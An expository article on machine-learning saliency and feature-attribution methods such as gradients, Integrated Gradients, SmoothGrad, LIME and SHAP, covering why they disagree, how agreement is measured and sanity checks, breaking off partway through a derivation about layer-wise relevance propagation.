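# Why saliency methods disagree about the same prediction, and how to tell whether an extended method is better

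## What saliency methods compute and how they are extended

Saliency methods are used to explain a single output of a machine-learning model. Each method takes a trained model and one input and gives every part of that input a score, which is meant to reflect how much that part mattered to the output. Researchers developed most of the early methods on neural networks that classify images, but people now also apply them to text and to tables of data such as credit records. Dozens of methods exist, and two of them often give very different scores for the same model and input. For an ordinary trained network, there are no known correct scores to check them against.

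Inception v3 is a neural network that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) ran it on photographs of gazelles and other subjects. For each photograph $x$, the network computes a score for every category and predicts the category with the highest score. The gazelle score is $f(x)$, and $x_i$ is a single feature of the input. Here a feature is a pixel, but in other cases it can be a patch of an image, a word or a table column. An attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, one per feature, for a single prediction. A saliency map is an attribution drawn as a heatmap over the photograph.

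That definition barely constrains the scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are as many unknown scores as features but only one output for them to account for, so infinitely many lists of scores would fit. Every method picks one by making some assumption about what it means for a feature to matter.

### Scores from the gradient

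The simplest assumption is that a pixel matters if a tiny change in it would change the gazelle score. The gradient method scores each feature by that rate of change:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

One backward pass through the network yields all the scores at once. Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the value of the feature:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

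In a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the product of gradient and input, $w_i x_i$, is exactly what feature $i$ adds to the total, which is the main argument for using it. But Smilkov and colleagues note that a feature with value zero always scores zero. If black has the value 0, the map never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

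Both methods depend on the slope at the input, and the function may be flat there. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. ReLU, a standard building block of these networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, so both methods give $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only input. This defect is usually called saturation.

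Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight path that ends at the input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The path starts at the reference input $x'$, often called the baseline, which represents the absence of features. For images, this is usually a black picture. The method fades the photograph in from black over 20 to 300 steps, takes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by the amount the pixel changed. The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the one-variable example, with a reference of 0, $x$ receives its full credit of 1.

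The attributions depend heavily on the reference input. A pixel equal to its reference value has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and scores zero however the network uses it, so black objects receive no attribution with a black reference, much as with gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list common alternatives, including the average of the data (a uniform grey image for ImageNet), a training example and a blurred copy of the input. Wang and colleagues add that zero often has its own meaning in tabular data, where an income of zero differs from a missing income. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference for which the network's output is near zero, so that the attributions sum to approximately the output itself, but many inputs meet that condition.

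Guided backpropagation interferes with the gradient on its way through the network. Ordinary backpropagation passes a signal backwards from the output, layer by layer, and each ReLU unit lets the signal through only if the unit was active on this input. Guided backpropagation also discards the signal wherever it is negative. If $z$ is the value that entered the unit and $R$ the signal arriving from the output side, the unit passes on

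$$R \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0]$$

where each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The maps come out crisp. The obvious drawback, according to Wang and colleagues, is that the method cannot identify features that counted against the class.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), stops at the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer holds a stack of small grids $A_1, \dots, A_K$, each recording where in the picture some learned pattern turned up. The weight $w_k$ of a grid is the gradient of $f$ with respect to its cells, averaged over the grid, and the map is the weighted sum with negative values set to zero:

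$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A_k\Big)$$

This gives one score per grid cell. Stretched to the size of the photograph, it is a soft blob somewhere over the gazelle.

### Scores from removing features

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP do not need gradients at all. They need only the ability to run the model on altered inputs. Occlusion removes one feature, or one patch, and records how far the score falls:

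$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with feature $i$ set to its reference value, for instance a grey square pasted over the gazelle's head.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on all of them and fits a simple linear model to the results. In its masking form, the linear model is

$$g(z) = a_0 + \sum_i a_i z_i$$

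where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present in the copy and 0 if it is masked. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit, and the coefficients $a_i$ are the attribution.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for dividing the joint payoff of a game among its players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ the set of all $n$ features. Then

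$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over all orders in which the features can be added one at a time. The number of feature sets doubles with every feature, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. KernelSHAP therefore samples some of the sets and fits a linear model of the same form as LIME's, with weights that make the exact solution equal the Shapley values. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly.

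Computing a SHAP value also requires choosing how to handle absent features. One can set an absent feature to a reference value, average the model's output over values that occur in the data, or average only over values that are consistent with the features still present. The second and third options agree only when the features are statistically independent, so a feature's SHAP value depends on which option is chosen.

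### Extensions and the defects behind them

Many newer saliency methods are extensions, meaning that they alter an older method. The older method is called the parent method. SmoothGrad is a clear example. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes it as an extension that works with any gradient-based explanation method, rather than an explanation method on its own.

The defect behind SmoothGrad was visual noise. A plain gradient map of the gazelle is full of bright specks, many of them nowhere near the animal. Smilkov and colleagues added random noise to the photograph, computed a map for each noisy copy and averaged the maps:

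$$\hat{a}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

In the SmoothGrad paper, noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range gave good-looking maps, and using more than 50 noisy copies of the image changed them little. The same averaging also made maps from Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation look cleaner.

It is much less clear whether the specks were an error. Smilkov and colleagues allow that the noisy maps might be faithful, with scattered pixels really being central to the network's decision. But they conjectured that the slope of $f$ fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. To illustrate this, they moved in small steps from one image to another that looked identical to a human. The network classified every image on the way correctly, yet the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly. This is decent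 evidence that the slope at one point is a poor summary of the slopes around it, but not that their average is closer to what the network used. Their only support for that was visual inspection of a random sample of 200 images, in which they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

Sarpong and Commey note that averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, gives exactly the gradient of a blurred version of $f$, in which each value is an average over noisy neighbours. SmoothGrad therefore has a precise meaning, but the function it describes is not quite the classifier that made the prediction. Versions that take absolute values before averaging lose this meaning.

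Integrated Gradients is itself an extension of the gradient, designed to address saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced it, defended it with axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate artefacts of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method. One axiom, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output on every possible input. They argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its type to satisfy a suitable list of axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, then offers four new sets of axioms that do single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. The mathematical case now looks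 stronger than it did in 2017. But axioms only rule methods out, and Wang and colleagues warn that satisfying them may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful or useful.

Guided Grad-CAM adds detail to Grad-CAM maps, which are class-specific but coarse, by combining them with guided backpropagation, which gives fine lines that depend rather little on the class. It enlarges the Grad-CAM map to full size and then, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes, multiplies the two maps element by element. A pixel therefore scores highly only if it has a high value in both maps. A fault in either map can carry over into the product.

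Extensions can themselves be extended. Wang and colleagues catalogue a family of methods derived from Integrated Gradients. Much of this work also addresses noise, which different researchers have traced to different steps of the calculation.

| Extension of Integrated Gradients | Defect | Alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | A single reference input is arbitrary and hides features that match it | Average over many reference inputs |
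| Blur Integrated Gradients | A reference is hard to choose, and fading in from it can create artefacts | Start from a heavily blurred copy and sharpen it |
| Split Integrated Gradients | Stretches of the path where the output barely moves still add to the scores | Stop once the output has made a set share of its rise |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | Irrelevant pixels with large gradients collect credit along a straight path | Change the pixels with the smallest gradients first |
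| Important Direction Gradient Integration | Each step runs partly in directions that leave the output unchanged | Keep only the part of the step that follows the gradient |

Several of these methods are based on the premise, stated explicitly by Wang and colleagues, that the noise comes mainly from flaws in the method and that the model does not really rely on the noisy pixels. *SmoothGrad* left open whether this is true. *AdaptGrad* (2024), a modification of SmoothGrad, starts from the observation that some of the noisy copies fall outside the bounds of valid inputs and so add noise to the map. The paper puts the proportion of such copies as high as 12.62 percent.

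### Instability and differences between models

Two saliency methods disagree, in the strict sense, when they give different explanations for the same model and input. People often confuse this with instability, where one method gives different explanations for two nearly identical inputs to the same model. The standard reference on instability is *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) by Ghorbani and colleagues. Adebayo and colleagues class it among the attacks on saliency methods, which show that someone can deliberately manipulate an explanation. The fluctuating pixel in *SmoothGrad* is a milder example, in which small random noise, rather than an attacker, changes the input.

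The problem has not gone away since. Sarpong and Commey state stability as the requirement that there be some constant $L$ with

$$\|a(x_1) - a(x_2)\| \le L\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

for all pairs of inputs, and they report that plain gradient maps fail it in practice. Still, curing instability would not cure disagreement. A method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly stable and perfectly useless, and two stable methods can differ on every image they ever receive.

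Confusion also arises when the method stays the same and the model changes. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, a single-author preprint from March, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets, then compared the models' SHAP attributions pair by pair on cases where all five predicted the same label. Across 20 of the datasets, 76.8 percent of these pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8.0 percent shared none. On a census dataset, for people whom both models classified identically, XGBoost (one of the tree-based models) consistently ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression ranked education, sex and age highest.

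Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to hypothesis class, the family of functions a type of model can represent. Unlike trees, a logistic regression without a product term cannot represent education paying off more with experience, so it divides credit among the features differently. Consistent with this, feature rankings were more similar between two tree-based models (an average rank correlation of 0.676, where 1 means identical order) than between a tree-based model and a logistic regression (0.415).

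In the headline number, two models count as differing even if they share two of their top three features. "Equivalent" here means only that the models gave the same yes-or-no label on the cases compared. They may differ in confidence and on other inputs, so they are different functions and no axiom requires their attributions to match. The study also used different versions of SHAP, TreeSHAP for the trees and a sampled KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so some of the gap between the two kinds of model could be disagreement between the two versions. When it used LIME for both, on five datasets, the gap in average correlation was 0.078, compared with 0.261 in the main study. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear fit, which makes different models look more alike by construction. That may well be right, but the main study's use of two SHAP estimators could also explain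 the difference.

Saliency methods can give different scores even for the same model and input, and it is not obvious what that means. Some of the methods may be wrong, they may all be right about different things, or scores of this kind may be the wrong thing to ask for. A more practical question is how to tell whether an altered method that produces a cleaner-looking map is also more faithful than the original, meaning that its attributions better reflect what the model used.

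## How much the methods disagree

To measure disagreement, researchers first have to decide which differences count. Raw scores are a poor guide because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares of the output are on different scales, so two explanations can rank every feature identically even when all their scores differ. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, therefore started by asking people who use these methods what they would call a disagreement. They published a revised version in 2024, and papers from 2026 still cite it as the work that formalised the problem.

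### What users count as a disagreement

The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work at three American companies in technology and finance. Twenty-two said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers recruited them through the companies' explainability groups and mailing lists, so these figures describe regular users of the methods rather than everyone who builds models.

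All but one of the interviewees thought the raw scores of different methods are not directly comparable. They wanted two explanations to lead to the same practical conclusion. For 21 of them, the set of top features, usually the first five to ten, was "the most critical piece of information". Many also checked whether each feature counted for or against the prediction (19), the order of the top features (18), and how particular features compared, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision (16). One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed on whether bankruptcy contributed positively or negatively.

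Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Four use only the $k$ features whose scores are largest in absolute value. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, which can be all of them.

COMPAS is a commercial program that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Suppose, for example, that a network predicts COMPAS will rate a defendant as high risk. Explanation A ranks five features in the order prior crimes, age, length of stay in jail, charge, sex. Explanation B ranks them prior crimes, length of stay, age, charge, sex. Age has a negative score in A and a positive score in B, and the signs of the other four features match.

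| Measure | What it computes | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ features that appear in both top-$k$ lists | 1 (top three) |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 1/3 (top three) |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 (top three) |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position and with the same sign | 1/3 (top three) |
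| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two orders | 0.9 (all five) |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order | 0.9 (all five) |

Both top threes contain prior crimes, age and length of stay, so feature agreement is 1. Only prior crimes keeps its position, which makes rank agreement 1/3. Prior crimes and length of stay keep their signs but age does not, so sign agreement is 2/3. Only prior crimes keeps both. Spearman's correlation uses the difference $d_i$ between the two positions of each feature:

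$$1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Age and length of stay each move by one place, so the sum of squared rank differences is 2 and the correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Five features form ten pairs, and the two explanations order only one pair differently, so pairwise rank agreement is also 0.9.

These two explanations agree completely, almost completely or by a third, depending on the measure. The reversed sign on age lowers only sign agreement, although 19 of the interviewees said they looked out for this kind of contradiction. Signed rank agreement also counts reversed signs as disagreements, but age already counted as one because its rank differs between the two explanations.

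The measures also give different average values for two random orderings of the features. Rank correlation averages 0 and pairwise rank agreement averages 0.5. With $n$ features, feature agreement for the top $k$ averages $k/n$ and rank agreement averages $1/n$, so both depend on the number of features. For example, COMPAS explanations use seven features, and any two sets of five drawn from seven share at least three, so feature agreement for the top five is always at least 0.6.

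### Results on tables, text and images

The study compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which make 15 pairs. Several of these methods rely on sampling, so their explanations could differ just because too few samples were used. For the tabular data, the researchers raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing significantly. On COMPAS, they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets of the seven features, which gives exact Shapley values. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain much of the disagreement they found.

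For a neural network trained on the COMPAS dataset, which covers 4,937 defendants, an earlier version of the paper reports negative rank correlations on multiple defendants for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods. The later revision reports them for 14. A negative correlation means that features near the top of one explanation tend to be near the bottom of the other. These counts don't show that the methods usually disagree, because the test set contains 1,482 defendants and, with only seven features, two methods that usually agree fairly well will still occasionally produce a negative correlation.

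The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad across all six measures, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. But the gradient and SmoothGrad both disagreed strongly with the other two methods, probably because those two multiply by the input, or by its distance from a reference, and the gradient and SmoothGrad do not. On this dataset, SmoothGrad therefore gave a ranking similar to that of its parent method, the gradient. The ranking from Integrated Gradients differed a lot from the gradient's but was close to that of gradient times input, a much simpler method.

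The methods disagreed more on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each, though the patterns were broadly the same. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a match is less likely with more features because there are more possible rankings. By chance alone, rank agreement would fall from about 0.14 with seven features to 0.05 with 20. They also found that the methods disagreed as much or more on neural networks than on logistic regression, and they suspect that disagreement grows with model complexity, though two tabular datasets are weak evidence for that.

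For text, Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word, to sort news items by topic. Over the top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. They call the disagreement severe. However, rank agreement requires a word to have exactly the same position in both rankings, and with about 44 words in a sentence, random orderings would score about 0.02. Other measures showed more agreement. The gradient and gradient times input, which reliably disagreed on COMPAS, had a feature agreement of 0.61, where chance would give about 0.25. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP. So the methods often picked some of the same words but seldom gave them the same rank.

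Agreement on images ranged from almost perfect to none. The researchers explained the predictions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP scored predefined regions of each photograph, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.90. The gradient-based methods scored individual pixels. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, about what two unrelated rankings would give, and the other gradient-based pairs also disagreed strongly.

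Krishna and colleagues infer from this contrast that disagreement may depend on how finely the image is divided. This is plausible because two maps can highlight the same gazelle but rank its thousands of pixels differently. But the comparison changes both the methods and the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on a linear fit, so they would probably be close on patches anyway. One could separate the two explanations by adding up the gradient-based scores within each patch and comparing the methods again.

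### Two text classifiers

A year earlier, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, had already found low agreement between methods on text. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is pairwise rank agreement stretched to run from −1 to 1. If $p$ is the share of feature pairs in the same order and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = 2p - 1$$

The COMPAS example above would score 0.8, and two random orderings would average 0.

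They compared LIME and Integrated Gradients with DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP and attention weights. DeepLIFT works backwards through the network and scores features by how far each unit's activation differs from its activation on a reference input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are SHAP variants based on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively. Attention weights are part of the model and determine how much each word contributes to its later calculations. The researchers applied every method to a BiLSTM classifier, which reads the text in both directions, and to DistilBERT, a small classifier that uses the Transformer architecture behind today's large language models. They took 500 random test examples for each of five tasks. Two tasks involved judging the sentiment of film reviews, and three involved the relation between two sentences, such as whether one contradicts the other.

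Excluding attention and comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant, the average $\tau$ was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. This means that, on average, two methods ordered about 71 percent of word pairs the same way on the BiLSTM and about 55 percent on DistilBERT, compared with 50 percent by chance. The gap was much larger for some pairs of methods. On one of the sentiment tasks, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a $\tau$ of 0.87 on the BiLSTM and 0.05 on DistilBERT. The methods and the task were the same, so the correlation between two methods depends partly on the model they explain.

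Neely and colleagues made these measurements to test a common way of evaluating explanation methods. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights are poor explanations, partly because they correlate weakly with gradient-based scores. Other researchers then began citing higher agreement with established methods as evidence that their own method was more faithful. By that standard, the DistilBERT results would mean that at most one of the tested methods is faithful.

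Neely and colleagues instead reject agreement with established methods as a standard, for two good reasons. No established method has been shown to be accurate enough to serve as the reference, so agreeing with one proves little. Several rankings of the same words may also be equally faithful. In a film review, a handful of strongly positive or negative words usually indicates the sentiment, and even human annotators may be unsure how to rank the rest. A correlation over all the words then counts differences that don't matter. They recommend running diagnostic tests on each method and using rank correlation only where the correct ranking is known.

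### Whether rank correlation exaggerates the disagreement

In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) accept that the order of unimportant words distorts the results, but blame the choice of measure. They illustrate this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great", which a classifier labels as positive. One explanation gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the six words before it scores that rise from 0.01 to 0.06 in steps of 0.01. The other gives "great" 0.80 and the other words the same six scores in reverse order.

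A reader would conclude from both explanations that "great" decided the prediction and the other words hardly counted, yet Kendall's $\tau$ between them is −0.43. The seven words form 21 pairs. Both explanations order the six pairs that include "great" in the same way, but they order the other 15 in opposite ways, so $\tau = (6-15)/21 = -0.43$. The top-$k$ measures are also partly affected. Feature agreement is 1 for the top word but only 1/3 for the top three, because the second and third places go to words with negligible scores.

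Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(b_i - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two methods' scores for word $i$, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are their averages. For the Rashomon sentence, $r$ is 0.99. Multiplying all of one method's scores by a positive number leaves $r$ unchanged, so the two methods don't need to use the same scale for Pearson's correlation. This answers part of the data scientists' objection to comparing raw scores.

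Jukić and colleagues then measured agreement on the same two kinds of classifier that Neely and colleagues used. Pearson's correlation was consistently higher than Kendall's $\tau$, often about twice as high. The table shows results for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on the two sentiment tasks that both studies included.

| Model and task | Kendall's $\tau$, Neely and colleagues | Kendall's $\tau$, Jukić and colleagues | Pearson's $r$, Jukić and colleagues |
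|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, SST-2 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The objection to rank correlation is sound, but these two methods still disagree when compared with Pearson's correlation, which is only 0.20 and 0.27 on DistilBERT. Jukić and colleagues also treat the higher values as a sign that Pearson's correlation is the better measure, but higher values could also mean that a measure is too lenient. Pearson's correlation depends heavily on the largest scores, so in the Rashomon example it would stay close to 1 whatever order the six small scores came in. That is fine if only the main feature matters, but not for a loan applicant who wants to know which of several modest factors counted most.

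The two studies also report very different values of $\tau$ for the BiLSTM, even though they compared the same two methods on the same task with the same measure. They used different word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model), and Neely and colleagues used 500 examples, while Jukić and colleagues used the whole test set. They may also have set up the explanation methods differently. It is not clear which of these caused the difference, but an agreement figure from one study clearly should not be treated as a constant for that pair of methods.

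*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which deals with detecting floods in satellite radar images, also uses "disagreement" for cases where the same method gives different attributions under different parameters. It cautions that methods which agree closely may all be wrong.

Jukić and colleagues suspected that the methods disagree when a network's internal representations of different words become too similar, which makes it hard to trace importance back to individual words. They then tried two training penalties to discourage this. The conicity penalty pushes the representations within a sentence apart, and the tying penalty keeps each representation close to its word's original embedding.

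Both penalties usually raised agreement. On a question classification task, conicity raised the BiLSTM's average $\tau$ from 0.37 to 0.77 and its Pearson correlation from 0.52 to 0.98. On one of the sentiment tasks, tying raised DistilBERT's average $\tau$ from 0.15 to 0.33. There were exceptions. For example, conicity lowered the BiLSTM's Pearson correlation on IMDb from 0.72 to 0.64. The penalties reduced accuracy only slightly, though the researchers had chosen penalty strengths that kept validation $F_1$, a standard accuracy score, within three points of the original models' scores. These results are good evidence that a model's training affects how much its explanations agree. They do not show that the explanations became more accurate, because the penalty produces a different model, and its explanations have to be judged against that model.

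They also found that the methods agreed very little on easy-to-learn examples, which the model classifies correctly and confidently throughout training, and less than on ambiguous examples. They had not expected this result, which shows that disagreement is not limited to examples where the model has low confidence.

The two groups disagree about which measure to use and about whether more than one ranking of features can be faithful. Jukić and colleagues assume that a trained model has only one true ranking for each decision, so when two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. Neely and colleagues think that several rankings could be equally faithful. No measure of agreement can settle this, because a low correlation is compatible with both views.

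These measurements also date from 2021 to 2024, and the newest architecture they cover is DistilBERT, which is very small by current standards. They show that disagreement is common, but not how much the methods disagree on today's large models.

### How practitioners choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also studied what people do when two explanations conflict. Their online study had 25 participants, 13 from academia and 12 from industry. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions, and each pair came from two methods applied to the same defendant. Participants judged how far the explanations agreed and, unless they saw complete agreement, said which one they would rely on.

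According to the paper's appendix, the researchers chose the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods. Even so, half the responses said the explanations mostly disagreed, and another 18 percent said they completely disagreed. Everyone who compared the gradient with SmoothGrad saw at least some agreement, and everyone who compared the gradient with Integrated Gradients saw some disagreement, which matches the calculated results.

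In 38 percent of cases, participants answered "it depends" rather than choose. Those who did choose usually gave one of three reasons. A third of the time, they thought one method was inherently better because of its theory or because it was newer. In 32 percent of cases they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, and in 23 percent they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Relying on intuition is risky because one reason to explain a model is to find out whether it relies on something it should not, and a participant who always picks the explanation that looks sensible would probably miss that.

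Participants chose KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad, LIME and Integrated Gradients most often. They chose SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients more often than the simpler gradient methods, which closely agree with those two on this dataset. Most of the reasons they gave for choosing Integrated Gradients were about its paper, for instance that it came after the gradient method and reported improvements. So people can choose an extension because it is newer, before anyone has shown that it is more faithful on their data.

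The study's most quoted figure is that 86 percent of participants resolved disagreements with ad hoc heuristics or did not know how to resolve them. It is based on only 14 of the 25 participants, those who had used explanation methods before and said they had run into disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best documentation, and five had no way to decide. Together, these 12 people make up the 86 percent. The sample is too small to show how common these habits are, but it gives no sign of a shared, principled procedure.

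The remaining two proposed to measure how faithful each explanation is and keep the better one. This is the most sensible of the answers, but it requires a trustworthy measure of faithfulness. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, a 2023 workshop paper, compared several such measures on tabular data and found that they disagree too.

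## The view that some methods are wrong and can be ruled out by tests

Researchers may be able to rule out bad methods even without a trustworthy measure of faithfulness. A method whose output does not depend on the model cannot explain the model, however convincing its pictures are. So when two methods disagree, researchers can first test each against a minimum condition and discard any that fails, without knowing the correct attribution. On this view, much of the disagreement comes from the continued use of methods that don't work, and it should shrink as tests rule them out.

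Adebayo and colleagues proposed the best-known tests of this kind, which check whether scrambling the model's weights or its training labels changes the attribution. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing them as the bare minimum for an explanation method.

### Scrambling the weights and the labels

In the first test, the researchers computed a saliency map for a trained network. They then replaced the weights of the top layer, which produces the category scores, with random numbers and computed the map again. They randomized each lower layer in turn, leaving the layers above it random, until no trained weights remained. This took 17 stages on Inception v3. In a variant, they randomized only one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else.

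At each stage they compared the new map with the original using Spearman's rank correlation, once on the signed scores and once on their absolute values, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and all the results were close to zero.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95 percent of them. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a method's explanations stay the same after the shuffle, they don't show anything about how a scan relates to its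 diagnosis.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. For example, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, whether the network was trained or all its weights were random.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image. An edge detector uses no model or training data, so it can serve as a control that any real explanation method should beat. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. Edges often coincide with the object in a photograph, so a viewer who expects the network to rely on that object can easily take its outline as confirmation.

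A network does not need to learn anything for its maps to show edges. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Let $u_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at position $(i,j)$ is active and 0 otherwise. Away from the border, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} u_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

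The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform region, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same score. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if $w$ is random.

Grad-CAM passed the tests, but the detail that Guided Grad-CAM adds to its maps comes from guided backpropagation, which failed. An extension can therefore look better than the method it extends because of the part of the map that depends least on the model.

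The claim that Guided Grad-CAM is completely independent of the model is probably too strong, though. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. The Grad-CAM map changes when the weights do, so the product should also change, at least in which region is bright, but Adebayo and colleagues report no change at all. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug in the original code that kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when early layers were random. The main finding about guided backpropagation still holds, because in their own run it gave the same map after they scrambled the last layer.

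### Why these methods fail

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what guided backpropagation does in a network with random weights. Take a network with one convolutional layer of filters $w_i$, and let $V_i$ be the weight that connects filter $i$, at the position of an image patch $y$, to the category score. The signal that guided backpropagation sends back to this patch is

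$$\sum_i \max(V_i, 0)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[w_i^\top y > 0]$$

Only filters that are active on the patch contribute. These filters point roughly in the direction of $y$, so the average of many of them is approximately a multiple of $y$. Guided backpropagation weights them by $\max(V_i,0)$, which is never negative, so the result is a copy of the patch. The ordinary gradient weights them by $V_i$, which is negative as often as positive when the weights are random, so the contributions cancel and leave noise.

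With enough filters, the guided backpropagation map is therefore approximately the input image, whichever category it is meant to explain. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for a fairly accurate copy when each filter covers 3×3 pixels in three colours. Their proof covers random networks, but they saw similar behaviour in a trained one. When they explained a different category for a photograph of a tabby cat, the gradient map changed greatly but the guided backpropagation map hardly did.

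Sixt and colleagues found the same defect in a wider family of methods, which pass a score back through the network by modified rules instead of using the gradient. One of the best known is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Some versions of LRP pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. The product $C$ of many such matrices approaches the form $C = c\gamma^\top$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are vectors. For any signal $v$ that arrives from the top layers,

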